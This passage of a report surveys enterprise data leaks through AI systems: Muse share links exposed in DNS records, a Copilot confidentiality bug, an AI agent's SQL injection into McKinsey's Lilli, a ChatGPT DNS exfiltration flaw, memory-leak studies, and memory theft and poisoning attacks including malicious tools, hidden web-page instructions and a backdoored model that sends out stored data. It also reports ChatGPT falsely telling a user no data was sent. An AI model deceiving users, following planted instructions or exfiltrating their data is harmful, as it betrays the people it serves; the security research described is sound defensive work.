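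Gottumukkala used the chatbot openly. CISA blocks ChatGPT by default but had given some employees a temporary exception, according to MeriTalk. The agency says he last used it in mid-July, but Politico reported warnings as late as the first week of August.

In February 2026 Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala for the review's findings and a list of the documents, and asked whether anyone had told OpenAI to remove the files. Without public answers, outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI kept the documents or whether it trained on them. The department moved Gottumukkala to another post later that month. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) links the move to wider concern about his qualifications, so the move is not evidence that the uploads caused harm.

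### Sharing links make chats public

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on September 8, 2026. Users could share a conversation through a link that never expired and opened for anyone who had it. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reports that the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links, although nobody had sent them to the firm.

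Claroc could do this because the host name of each link contained the conversation's title and a random code, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). A host name is the part of a web address that identifies the server, and a device has to look it up in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, before it can open the page. Commercial services keep searchable records of these lookups, so a conversation's title and code could appear there once somebody had opened the shared page. If Meta had put the title and code after the host name, the lookup would not have contained them.

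Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were mundane, but one listed a year of vacations for dozens of employees at a US workplace, which a fraudster could use to impersonate someone who was away. Another contained a job candidate's notes for a confidential recruitment call with a leading AI lab, including the lab's internal contact and the meeting time. The researchers found 6,800 links, which Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, mistakenly gives as the number of conversations they accessed.

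Claroc told Meta about the problem on October 8 and said it had no evidence of misuse. Meta then paused the sharing feature. When researchers tried 40 of the pages again, none opened, but the pages' addresses were still in the DNS records, according to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026). If the engineer had shared a chat whose title included the customer's name and the words "price list", the title would still be readable in those records.

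The risk had already appeared in 2025, when shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations turned up in search engine results. Employees could also sign up for Muse on their own and connect the agent to their email and calendars without their employer knowing.

### An internal assistant reads what it should skip

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's email and documents to answer questions. An organization can keep it away from sensitive material with data loss prevention (DLP), software that detects sensitive content and blocks or logs its movement. One such safeguard failed in early 2026. Employees labeled emails confidential, and a DLP rule was supposed to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label.

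Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working. The author sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

The rule had stopped working for two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Customers reported this on January 21. In a February 3 advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue", and a fix was reaching customers by February 10. It is unclear when the fault began. CPO Magazine warned that the fault could have affected confidential emails from any time before February 20.

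Microsoft said in its defense that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. This is reasonable, because Copilot was showing users messages from their own mailboxes. But ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* also quotes the company as saying that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with Copilot having ignored a DLP rule.

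The fault could still have led to a disclosure if an employee asked for a summary of a project and forwarded it to colleagues without noticing that part of it came from a confidential email. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message often contains the earlier messages in the thread, so the summary could also have disclosed text written by other people.

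### Outsiders reach the AI system's database

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal assistant called Lilli, which answers employees' questions from the firm's own research. On February 28, 2026, CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at Lilli without giving it a password. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could read and change the production database within two hours. It got in as follows:

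1. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which other software can send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them did not require a login.
2. One of those 22 saved employees' searches in the database. The software handled the search text safely, but it copied the names of the data fields straight into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases.
3. The agent put its own SQL code where a field name belonged. Each error message revealed a little more about the structure of the command, and after 15 rounds the database began to return live data.

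This technique, called SQL injection, is decades old. CodeWall said it had reached 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The agent could also have rewritten the instructions that govern Lilli's answers, because McKinsey kept them in the same database. An attacker could have changed those instructions to make Lilli insert confidential details into text that consultants would send to clients.

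McKinsey closed the open endpoints on March 2, the day after CodeWall reported them. McKinsey (2026) said in a statement that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. According to ig.technology, McKinsey also said the underlying files were stored separately and never at risk.

These accounts may be compatible. CodeWall published no screenshots or working commands, and BeyondMachines says its totals may be counts of database rows rather than records the agent retrieved, since an agent can count 46.5 million messages without reading them. CodeWall had a product to sell, but its founder told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the blog post before publication. If so, CodeWall probably didn't invent the break-in. Neither company has established how long the vulnerability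 existed before February 28, and Lilli had been in use for more than two years.

A simpler failure exposed customer data at Sears Home Services, an appliance repair business, around the same time. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three of the company's databases online with no password or encryption. They contained 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from its AI chatbots and voice agents, along with names, home addresses and phone numbers. Some recordings ran for hours and picked up household noise after the call had ended. Public access ended shortly after Fowler reported the problem. Wharton lists identity theft and voice cloning as risks but does not report that either occurred.

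The model was not at fault in either case. D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that Lilli's model "became the interface to a compromised application". An AI system can still make an ordinary database failure more serious, because employees type things into a chat that they might never put in a document, and the software stores it all in one place.

### A flaw lets data out of a private chat

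ChatGPT can analyze a file that a user uploads by running code in an isolated environment, which OpenAI had blocked from connecting directly to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the environment could still make DNS lookups, which an attacker could use to take data out.

The method works because whoever controls a domain can see the lookups for names within it. Suppose an attacker controls example.com. Code running inside ChatGPT could look up "price-4200.example.com", and the request would carry the number 4200 to the attacker's server. The code could split longer text across several lookups. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before it sends data to an outside service, but it didn't classify a lookup as sending data, so it gave no warning.

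An attacker first had to get a malicious prompt into the conversation. For example, they could advertise it online as a trick for unlocking paid features, and an engineer might paste it into a chat before adding a billing file. They could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose. Check Point demonstrated this with one that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results, the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. The user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT said it had not.

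OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously. Check Point has a commercial interest in reporting such flaws because it sells products that guard against these attacks (Security MEA, *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security*), but OpenAI confirmed the problem.

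Researchers have found other ways data can leak from ChatGPT. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* describes a 2025 demonstration in which a single document containing hidden instructions could expose data from a user's connected Google Drive. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported a hidden channel between separate ChatGPT accounts.

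### Whether model weights played a part

| Case | Who received the data or could have obtained it | How long the exposure lasted | Misuse | Role of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | OpenAI | Unknown | None known | None shown |
| CISA | OpenAI | Unknown | None known | Possible but unconfirmed |
| Muse links | Anyone who searched the DNS archives | About six weeks at most | None known | None |
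| Copilot | The user's own assistant | At least three weeks | None known | None |
| Lilli | Anyone who found the open endpoints | Unknown | None found by McKinsey | None |
| Sears | Anyone who found the databases | Unknown | None known | A possible reason for keeping the logs |
| ChatGPT flaw | The author of a malicious prompt or custom GPT | Unknown | None known | None |

None of these exposures depended on a model learning the data. If OpenAI did train on the CISA documents, it did so after they had left the agency's control. Most of the other cases resulted from failures of storage, permissions or sharing. The ChatGPT flaw fits less well, because it was a gap in the barrier around the computer that ran the code. The chat was private, and its storage was not at fault.

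Training may still contribute to leaks indirectly by giving companies a reason to keep data, which can leak even if they never train a model on it. According to Wharton's account, the Sears exposure was so large partly because of the practice of logging every interaction for training or quality purposes.

Leaks from model weights may also be missing from this record because they are harder to detect. Claroc could search DNS archives, CodeWall could watch a database respond, and Copilot users could recognize emails they had labeled themselves. Extracting data from a model's weights would look like any other chat in the provider's logs. It might also happen a year or more after an employee submitted the data, when nobody would connect the two events.

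Security firms found several of these problems, and they tend to look for flaws they can prove. CodeWall demonstrated access to a database in two hours, but outsiders usually can't confirm that a model has memorized a private document.

ITPro mentions that researchers found thousands of corporate secrets in one popular AI training dataset. The finding shows that confidential data can reach training sets, but it doesn't establish that any model memorized the secrets.

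Thefts by the other routes can go unnoticed too. A thief who opened a shared Muse page would have looked like an ordinary visitor, and a thief who finds an unsecured database has no reason to announce it. Counting known incidents therefore can't show each route's share of the total risk.

The pattern is probably still accurate for consumer chatbots, because many conditions must hold before someone can recover a pasted file from a model's weights, while someone who found a Muse link only had to open it.

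The pattern in recorded leaks is a poor guide to models that companies fine-tune on their own records. These models can leak secrets that appear many times in the records. If an employee extracted a colleague's salary from such a model, the leak would happen inside the company, so security researchers and journalists would be unlikely to hear of it.

### What vendors' figures on uploads measure

Few incidents become public, so articles about AI leaks often rely on statistics from companies that sell protection against leaks. One such company, Zscaler, runs a cloud service that inspects traffic between its customers' employees and the internet. Its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) counts 410 million violations of data loss prevention rules involving ChatGPT between June and December 2025.

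Zscaler defines a violation as a case in which sensitive information "attempts to leave the organization through an AI application and is stopped by policy". A blocked upload is therefore neither a leak nor a disclosure, because the provider never receives the data. Claremont Graduate University's *New Release* (2025), an article about Zscaler's previous findings, confuses blocked uploads with leaks. It says the incidents were "actually blocked", but then lists 1.3 million Social Security numbers "leaked to AI tools".

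The 410 million figure counts events, not employees or documents. According to Zscaler's press release, the events come from a customer base of about 9,000 organizations, an average of roughly 45,000 per organization. The most common violations for ChatGPT involved names and national identification numbers. A rule that looks for names may stop a harmless email as well as a client list, and software that repeatedly sends the same file could break the same rule many times a day.

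Zscaler also reports that ChatGPT violations rose by 99.3% in a year, which implies about 206 million in the earlier period. But according to the Claremont article, Zscaler counted 4.2 million violations across AI applications in 2024. The two counts must use different methods or cover different things, so combining them would not give a valid trend. Much of the 99.3% rise, if correct, may reflect heavier use, since Zscaler reports that overall AI traffic grew by 83%.

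Zscaler found that customers transferred 18,033 terabytes of data to AI applications in 2025, 93% more than the year before. The total includes both sensitive and non-sensitive data. The largest share went to Grammarly, a writing assistant that processes routine emails as well as confidential ones. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) misreports the increase as one in sensitive data. The same outlet, Infosecurity Magazine, had correctly described it as a rise in enterprise data of any kind in *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%*.

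Zscaler benefits from reporting large numbers because it sells the software that blocks these uploads. Its report warns that without that software the data "would have been exposed". The count is good evidence that employees often try to send restricted material to AI services. It is little help in estimating how much gets through, because Zscaler can't count an upload from a personal phone that bypasses its service.

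Another widely repeated statistic, that 77% of employees paste company secrets into ChatGPT, comes from LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025). LayerX sells software that monitors what employees do in their browsers. An earlier study, LayerX's *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025* (2025), drew its data from the company's own customers, who may differ from organizations that don't pay for browser monitoring.

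Accounts of the LayerX report disagree about what the 77% measures:

- **Employees who use AI tools.** Briefly's *Employees regularly paste company secrets into ChatGPT*, an extract from a news article, has 45% of employees using AI tools and 77% of those users pasting data into them. That would be about 35% of all employees, and the data they paste need not be secret.
- **Visits to AI services.** Underhill (2025), in *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, contradicts the article's own headline. In the text, 77% is ChatGPT's share of access to online language models, and about 18% of employees paste data into AI tools. The text of People Matters' *77% of employees share company secrets on ChatGPT* also gives 77% as ChatGPT's share.
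- **All employees.** OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* has 77% of employees pasting sensitive company data, a claim that neither of the other versions supports.

The figures of 35% and 18% also conflict, perhaps because of how LayerX defined an employee, a tool or a period of use. Underhill adds that more than half of the pastes included corporate information. A few heavy users could account for most of the pastes, so fewer than half of the 18% may have pasted any corporate information. Corporate information is also a broader category than confidential data, and could include a published press release.

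The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, classified the survey as an incident in which harm had already occurred. But LayerX's software recorded what employees pasted into their browsers, not who read it afterward.

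## How persistent memory reveals information without an attacker

Suppose that two months after repairing the billing file, the engineer asks the same assistant to draft a price quote for a different customer. The draft offers "the same 20% discount" that the first customer gets. The assistant had saved a note from the debugging chat, and the software added that note to the model's input. The disclosure involved no outside attacker and no change to the model's weights.

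### How an assistant remembers

Providers publish few details of their memory systems, but a typical design works like this:

1. **Selecting.** A model picks out details from a conversation that may be useful later. Users rarely ask for this. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, cite earlier research in which users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries.
2. **Summarizing.** The model rewrites the details as short statements. The prompt for one research system, *MEMOIR* (2026), asks for one fact per line, such as "Grandma gave Caroline a necklace." It also asks for facts that emerge only from connecting several entries.
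3. **Storing.** The software saves the statements under the user's account, often indexed by meaning, like the documents in a retrieval system.
4. **Merging.** The system compares new facts with old ones. In Mem0, a published memory system, a model decides whether to add each new fact, update or delete an older one, or change nothing.
5. **Retrieving.** When the user returns, the software looks for notes that resemble the new message. Simpler designs skip this step and load every note.
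6. **Adding to the input.** The software places the notes in the context window with the user's message.

Merging doesn't always remove old guesses. In a test in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), GPT-5.5 added about 15 inferred traits to a user's profile each round and removed almost none, so a profile held about 125 after eight rounds. GPT-5.4-nano replaced most of the traits each round and ended with about 15.

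Notes can also describe people who never used the assistant. *MemShift* (2026) reports that profiles AI systems derive from a user's data include facts about the user's contacts, such as their employers and cities. The engineer's profile could likewise include the customer's discount.

Products combine several kinds of memory, which differ in how far a fact can travel:

| Kind of memory | What the software keeps | Where it can reappear |
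|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Short statements about the user | Any later conversation |
| Search over past chats | The conversations or summaries of them | Conversations on a similar subject |
| Project memory | Notes and files for one workspace | Other conversations in that project |
| An agent's files | Notes the agent writes to a folder | Any task in which an agent opens the folder |

Project memory would have kept the discount out of the second customer's quote if the engineer had used a separate project for each customer. But if colleagues share a project, its notes may reach all of them.

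ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all turn memory on by default. To find out what they save, Jarin and colleagues invented two people with 83 personal details each and had them chat with free accounts in June and July 2026. The researchers then deleted the chat history, looked at the memory that users can see and asked each assistant what it remembered. ChatGPT had kept 81% of the details, even though the invented users had never asked it to remember anything. Copilot had kept 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%, although Claude had kept every financial detail.

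These figures rose when the invented users pasted in emails or documents that contained words such as "remember" and then asked for a summary or a rewrite. Copilot kept 65% of the details and Claude kept 47%. An employee could trigger the same behavior by pasting a manager's email that says "Remember that this client pays 20% less."

The memory page that users can open showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. In one case, ChatGPT described a user's drug use even though the page didn't mention it. Some of the gap may come from deleted chats, because all five services in the study could still reveal some details after the researchers had deleted everything.

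Memory systems and model weights leak information differently. In the main fine-tuning experiment by Noor and colleagues, models almost never output a secret that had appeared only once. But a memory system can store a fact after a single mention and is designed to retrieve it later.

### When a remembered fact reaches the wrong person

The discount belonged in the debugging chat, and both the engineer and the assistant were allowed to know it. The failure occurred when it moved into another customer's quote. Researchers describe such failures using contextual integrity, a theory that the scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a particular flow of information is appropriate depends on the people's roles, their purpose and the norms of the setting, rather than on a division between public and private information. An employee's salary may belong in a loan application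 but not in a message to an emergency room.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such norms. They created ten fictional people, each with about 147 remembered facts, and asked models to write messages on their behalf to landlords, doctors, employers and others. For each task, they labeled facts as necessary or inappropriate to share. In one task, the model had to tell a company's benefits coordinator about a change in an employee's life. The coordinator might need to know about a divorce, but the model's message also gave the court and the case number.

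Each task ran five times, and a fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong. GPT-4o leaked 15% of the facts and included 44% of the necessary facts in its messages. GPT-5 leaked 25% and included 57%, while Qwen-3 32B leaked 69% and included 58%.

These percentages measure the share of a person's facts that leaked, not the share of messages that contained a leak. With GPT-5, about a quarter of a person's facts eventually reached someone who shouldn't have had them. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's figure rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Small risks add up over many messages, as they do over repeated extraction attempts.

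Telling GPT-5 to share less reduced leaks, but its messages also left out more of what the recipient needed. It often chose the right subject but gave too much detail, such as unneeded financial information in a message to a financial aid office. Adding more irrelevant facts to its memory steadily increased leaks.

Companies could make the problem worse by customizing models. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same test and found that models became worse at telling necessary facts from inappropriate ones after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning for helpfulness. The problem also extends beyond personal memory to internal company information. In *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, workplace agents that retrieved such information had violation rates of 15.8–50.9%.

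Newer models are better at not stating a secret outright, but their messages can still reveal it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models by having them answer routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. The models' memory included records that pointed to one sensitive fact the task didn't require, such as a health condition or money trouble. A second model then read only the reply and guessed the fact.

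An assistant booking a hotel for an employee with diabetes might ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but the company's travel coordinator can infer it. Asking only whether the room has a refrigerator would meet the same need without revealing the reason.

| Model | Named the fact | Named it when told not to overshare | Reader's first guess correct when told not to overshare |
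|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The last column excludes correct guesses that the reader would have made anyway. Unlike in the earlier test, the instruction barely affected how well the models did the tasks, probably because these tasks didn't require the sensitive facts. Removing the condition's name from GPT-6.1-Sol's memory didn't help conceal it either, because the supplies and appointments still pointed to the condition.

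The figures probably overstate what an ordinary recipient would notice, because Huang and colleagues told the guessing model to look for private traits and counted a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away. A coordinator reads only one email and may not think about the breakfast request. But Li, Xiao and colleagues found in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) that a recipient who is looking for private traits can learn more by sending a series of ordinary requests.

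### Secrets that no single conversation contains

An assistant can also reveal something the user never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, the user comes across a public directory which shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a named clinic. These items are harmless individually, but together they show that the user will attend counseling at that clinic on that date, and the assistant might say so when the user asks for a packing list.

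Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. The researchers checked that the full set of sessions revealed the secret, that no single session did, and that the later task didn't require it. They then ran the sessions through six memory systems. Each system passed up to five notes to the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, which had instructions not to volunteer unnecessary private facts.

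The table tracks three clues, the service, place and date, through each stage. The first two columns of figures show how often all three were present. The last column shows the share of cases in which at least two of three answers linked all the clues to the right person.

| Memory system | In storage | After retrieval | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100% | 100% | 13.9% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
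| Mem0 | 99.7% | 64.8% | 9.4% |
| SimpleMem | 100% | 81.5% | 9.4% |
| MemoryBank | 99.8% | 98.4% | 8.7% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 60.2% | 5.9% |

LangMem leaked the least, partly because in many cases it never saved all the clues. Mem0 saved them but often didn't retrieve them all. These gaps were not deliberate protection for the secret, and a different question might have retrieved the clues that Mem0 missed.

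When the model received the complete conversations instead of notes, it revealed the secret in 22.9% of cases. Memory was therefore safer on average, but not in every case. Organizing notes can make a connection easier to see, and 15 of the 40 secrets that the model revealed with A-Mem were ones it did not reveal when it had the full conversations.

To test the role of links between notes, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that connected them, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A filter that checks each note for sensitive words would miss this risk, because the links between notes reveal the secret.

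One remedy, passing on only one note, eliminated disclosure with A-Mem, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.1% to 13.2%. A stronger privacy instruction cut MemGPT's disclosure rate by about half but hardly helped A-Mem. Using a second model to edit the finished answer removed nearly all the leaks without reducing task completion, but that model had information about what each task permitted, which a real service might not have.

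### How memory draws out more information

The tests above start with a fixed set of memories. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested whether an assistant that uses its memory also causes people to disclose more. They built 300 simulated users from US Census records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income, citizenship and health insurance. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the users and brought everyday requests to an assistant over 80 sessions.

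The assistant summarized every session, whether or not it could use the summaries in later conversations. At regular intervals, a model read the whole record and guessed the user's attributes. The study's "leakage" figure is the share it guessed correctly. Nobody outside the service had seen the record, so the figure measures what the record would reveal to someone who obtained it.

| Assistant's model | Leakage without memory | Leakage with memory |
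|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |

The totals are high partly because many attributes have only a few possible values, so a model can often guess them. The differences are more informative. They generally grew over the 80 sessions, and they appeared even though users wrote less when the assistant had memory.

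The extra information came from a loop in which the assistant used what it had saved and users replied with more. In one exchange, a user mentioned changing shifts, and the assistant saved this. In a later session, its answer assumed the user worked shifts. The user agreed and added a detail, which the assistant also saved. More than a third of the responses with memory carried forward something from an earlier session in this way. Users' opening messages revealed attributes at nearly the same rate with and without memory, but after the assistant had replied, users stated an attribute in 18.5% of their messages with memory and 12.1% without it.

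Each pass through the loop made the next more likely. Starting at session 40, the researchers removed the assistant's references to certain attributes for ten sessions. Users' later disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as the effect on their next messages alone would predict.

When a model makes a wrong assumption about a user, the user can either reveal the right answer by correcting it or let the error stand. Refusing to answer can also reveal information. In runs where simulated users were told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess next that the user was uninsured. This made its guesses more accurate for uninsured users, but it also mislabeled more insured users.

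Kaneko and colleagues used the two open-weight models to compare several ways to weaken the loop. A separate model rated the answers out of five for helpfulness and for how well they followed on from earlier sessions.

| Arrangement | Leakage | Helpfulness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, blocking messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
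| Memory, blocking messages that even hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Memory, anonymizing notes before saving them | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, with an instruction to the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction barred the assistant from stating, assuming or asking users to confirm their attributes unless they raised the subject. It preserved more quality than filtering because it restricted only what the assistant said. The assistant could still use what someone had asked for, tried or preferred, while filters removed some of that information along with the personal details. But the instruction only reduced leakage to the level without memory, and the record could still reveal about half of the attributes.

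### What simulated users can show

Researchers use invented users because it would be unethical to fill real people's accounts with secrets and wait for them to leak. They know every correct answer for these users and can repeat the same requests with memory on and off, which gives good evidence that memory caused the differences they measured.

Simulations can't show how often these leaks happen at work. Yang and colleagues started each case with a secret and wrote clues to fit it, so the 13.9% figure doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary employee's assistant will reveal something. They also used models with at most 31 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may behave differently. The CIMemories test used GPT-5 to label which facts were inappropriate to share, and real colleagues might disagree with those labels.

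A small trial suggests that the loop also affects real people. Eight volunteers brought their own problems to an assistant for 30 sessions each, while the researchers switched its memory on and off. The researchers told them not to state any of eight attributes, but by the end the model had correctly inferred three to six for each volunteer. For every volunteer, it first inferred more of these with memory on than with memory off. For seven of the eight, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't recall mentioning. The volunteers also confirmed the assistant's assumptions more often than comparable simulated users did, so the simulation may understate the effect.

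### Whether memory is worth the cost

In the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, memory raised leakage by 5 to 8 percentage points but made answers clearly better. Without memory, people would have to repeat themselves and might paste the same confidential file again. In MemJoin, the model refused all or part of the request in 53% of answers without any history and in 10% or less with retrieved notes, but task completion rose only from 12.8% to 13.5–20.1%.

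Leakage also depends on the form of the memory. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of tests on one task when it had a user's full history, and in 6.5% when it had a summary. But GPT-5.5 became slightly worse at avoiding unwanted personalization when it used summaries. In the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, retrieving only a few relevant notes also reduced the extra leakage, but it lowered quality somewhat.

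A note about the engineer's preferred programming languages saves time and would do little harm in the wrong email. A note about one customer's discount is useful only in work for that customer and could do serious damage anywhere else. Memory is therefore easiest to justify when an assistant serves one person on one project, and hardest when someone uses the same account to write to several clients.

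## How persistent memory can be stolen or planted

The assistant revealed the first customer's discount by accident, but an attacker could also steal that note deliberately by getting access to what the memory holds. An attacker can also plant a note, often called memory poisoning, by getting the assistant to save text that changes its behavior in later sessions. Theft exposes existing notes, while a planted note can also expose what the user types in those later sessions.

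In both attacks, the attacker supplies text that the agent reads during its normal work, and the agent then uses its own access to fetch, send or save something. The attacker doesn't need to break into the database that holds the notes.

| Attacker | Access needed | Theft | Planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another user | An account on an agent whose users share one memory | Asks questions that bring up other people's records | Makes requests that the agent saves and reuses for others |
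| The developer of a malicious tool | A tool that the victim's agent calls | Gets the agent to include notes in its requests to the tool | Returns text that the agent saves |
| The author of a web page, email or document | The victim's agent reads it | Hides instructions to send notes out | Hides instructions to save a note |

### Theft by another user

Suppose the engineer's company runs a help-desk agent with one memory shared by all staff, so it can reuse solutions that worked before. The engineer's question about the billing file goes into that memory. A colleague who isn't allowed to see customers' prices could ask the agent about billing errors and tell it to repeat whatever records it finds.

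*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several published attacks that extract records from an AI system's memory by asking it questions. MEXTRA (2025) asks about many unrelated topics to see which records come up. Other attacks use the records they have already obtained to choose the next question. *ADAM* estimates what kinds of data the memory contains and then asks the questions likely to reveal the most. The highest success rate it reports is 100%.

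Providers can block these attacks by giving each user a separate memory. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory company Mem0 all tie each note to a user's account or identifier, so an attacker's questions retrieve only the attacker's own notes. A company that sets up a shared agent for its staff gives up this protection among them.

### Theft through a tool

Keeping each user's notes separate doesn't stop a malicious tool from stealing them, because the separation only controls whose notes a request can fetch. The engineer's agent is allowed to fetch the engineer's notes, and they leak if it then includes them in a request to an outside service. This can happen without an attack. For example, an agent booking a medical appointment may send the clinic's software a health condition stored in its memory.

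Gao and colleagues designed an attack, SPORE, that causes such leaks deliberately. The attacker publishes a useful tool, such as a weather service, and waits for people to connect it to their agents. The attacker can later change what the tool returns without changing anything on the user's side. Many agents add a tool's reply to the model's input and search memory for notes that resemble the reply, so a malicious reply can influence both which notes the agent fetches and what the agent does with them.

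To test this, the researchers loaded 200 records from a public set of patient-doctor conversations into the memory of an agent running GPT-5-mini and varied how often the user called the malicious tool.

| Calls to the tool by the user | Later activity | Share of records stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None needed | 80.0% |
| 20 | Unrelated questions in the same sessions | 47.0% |
| 1 | Unrelated questions in the same session | 14.0% |
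| 1 | 200 routine questions in new sessions | 76.5% |

The paper treats the first case as unlimited access because the attacker gets a new opportunity with every request. Agent software usually limits the number of tool calls per request, so an attacker with fewer opportunities has to keep the attack going between them. In the last case, the tool got the agent to save a note that restarted the theft whenever a later question caused the agent to retrieve it. With this note, the attacker stole more through a single call than through 20 calls without one.

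That result depended partly on the later questions resembling the subject of the planted note. When they were less similar, the attack took 42.0% of the records. An attentive user might also have noticed a problem, because with 200 calls the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the user's requests.

The design of the memory also affected how much was stolen. In the test with 200 calls, the stolen share rose from about 60% when the agent fetched two records at a time to 90.5% when it fetched six. A memory system that filtered and summarized its records lost 55.0%. MEXTRA, which the researchers adapted to work through a tool, obtained 3.0% from the standard system, and the best of the earlier attacks obtained 30.0%.

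A tool used by many people could collect records from all of them. Some agents also send the tool a login token that identifies the user, which would let the tool's developer sort the stolen records by person.

### Theft by outsiders and through a tampered model

An attacker can use a web page to steal an AI agent's memory without the victim installing anything. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes pages with hidden instructions that lead an agent to send out its memory in a series of web requests. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which could have exposed private information from users' memories. Both companies work in security, and Tencent's article promotes its own scanning software.

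Running a model on the company's own machines may not protect stored data if someone has tampered with the model. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned open models to behave normally until a question contained certain ordinary words from a chosen field, such as medicine. The model then looked up the user's stored details and sent them to an outside server in what looked like a search request. The attack requires the victim to download the altered model and give it access to both memory and the internet, so a strict list of servers the model may contact would reduce the risk.

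An attacker may also learn what a memory contains without obtaining any of its text. Li and colleagues inferred private traits through ordinary requests, using an attack called UMPeek. It is designed for someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a supplier, who watches what the agent chooses when a request leaves the choice open. If the agent recommends vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, the attacker can ask it to arrange catering and see whether it chooses vegetarian food again. Across four benchmarks, UMPeek scored more than six times as high as the best competing attack at recovering facts about users.

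### Why a planted note outlasts its session

An ordinary prompt injection stops working when the conversation ends, because the hostile text is no longer in the context window. But if the agent has saved a note from that text, the software can load the note into later conversations. Deleting the email or closing the web page that contained the hostile text doesn't remove the note.

According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the attacker has to make the agent save a note, control its contents, and have it retrieved later, when it can affect the agent's behavior. The retrieval needs no further action by the attacker. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks notes by similarity and never checks whether they are trustworthy. When the user asks about invoices, a planted note about invoices can rank as highly as a genuine one.

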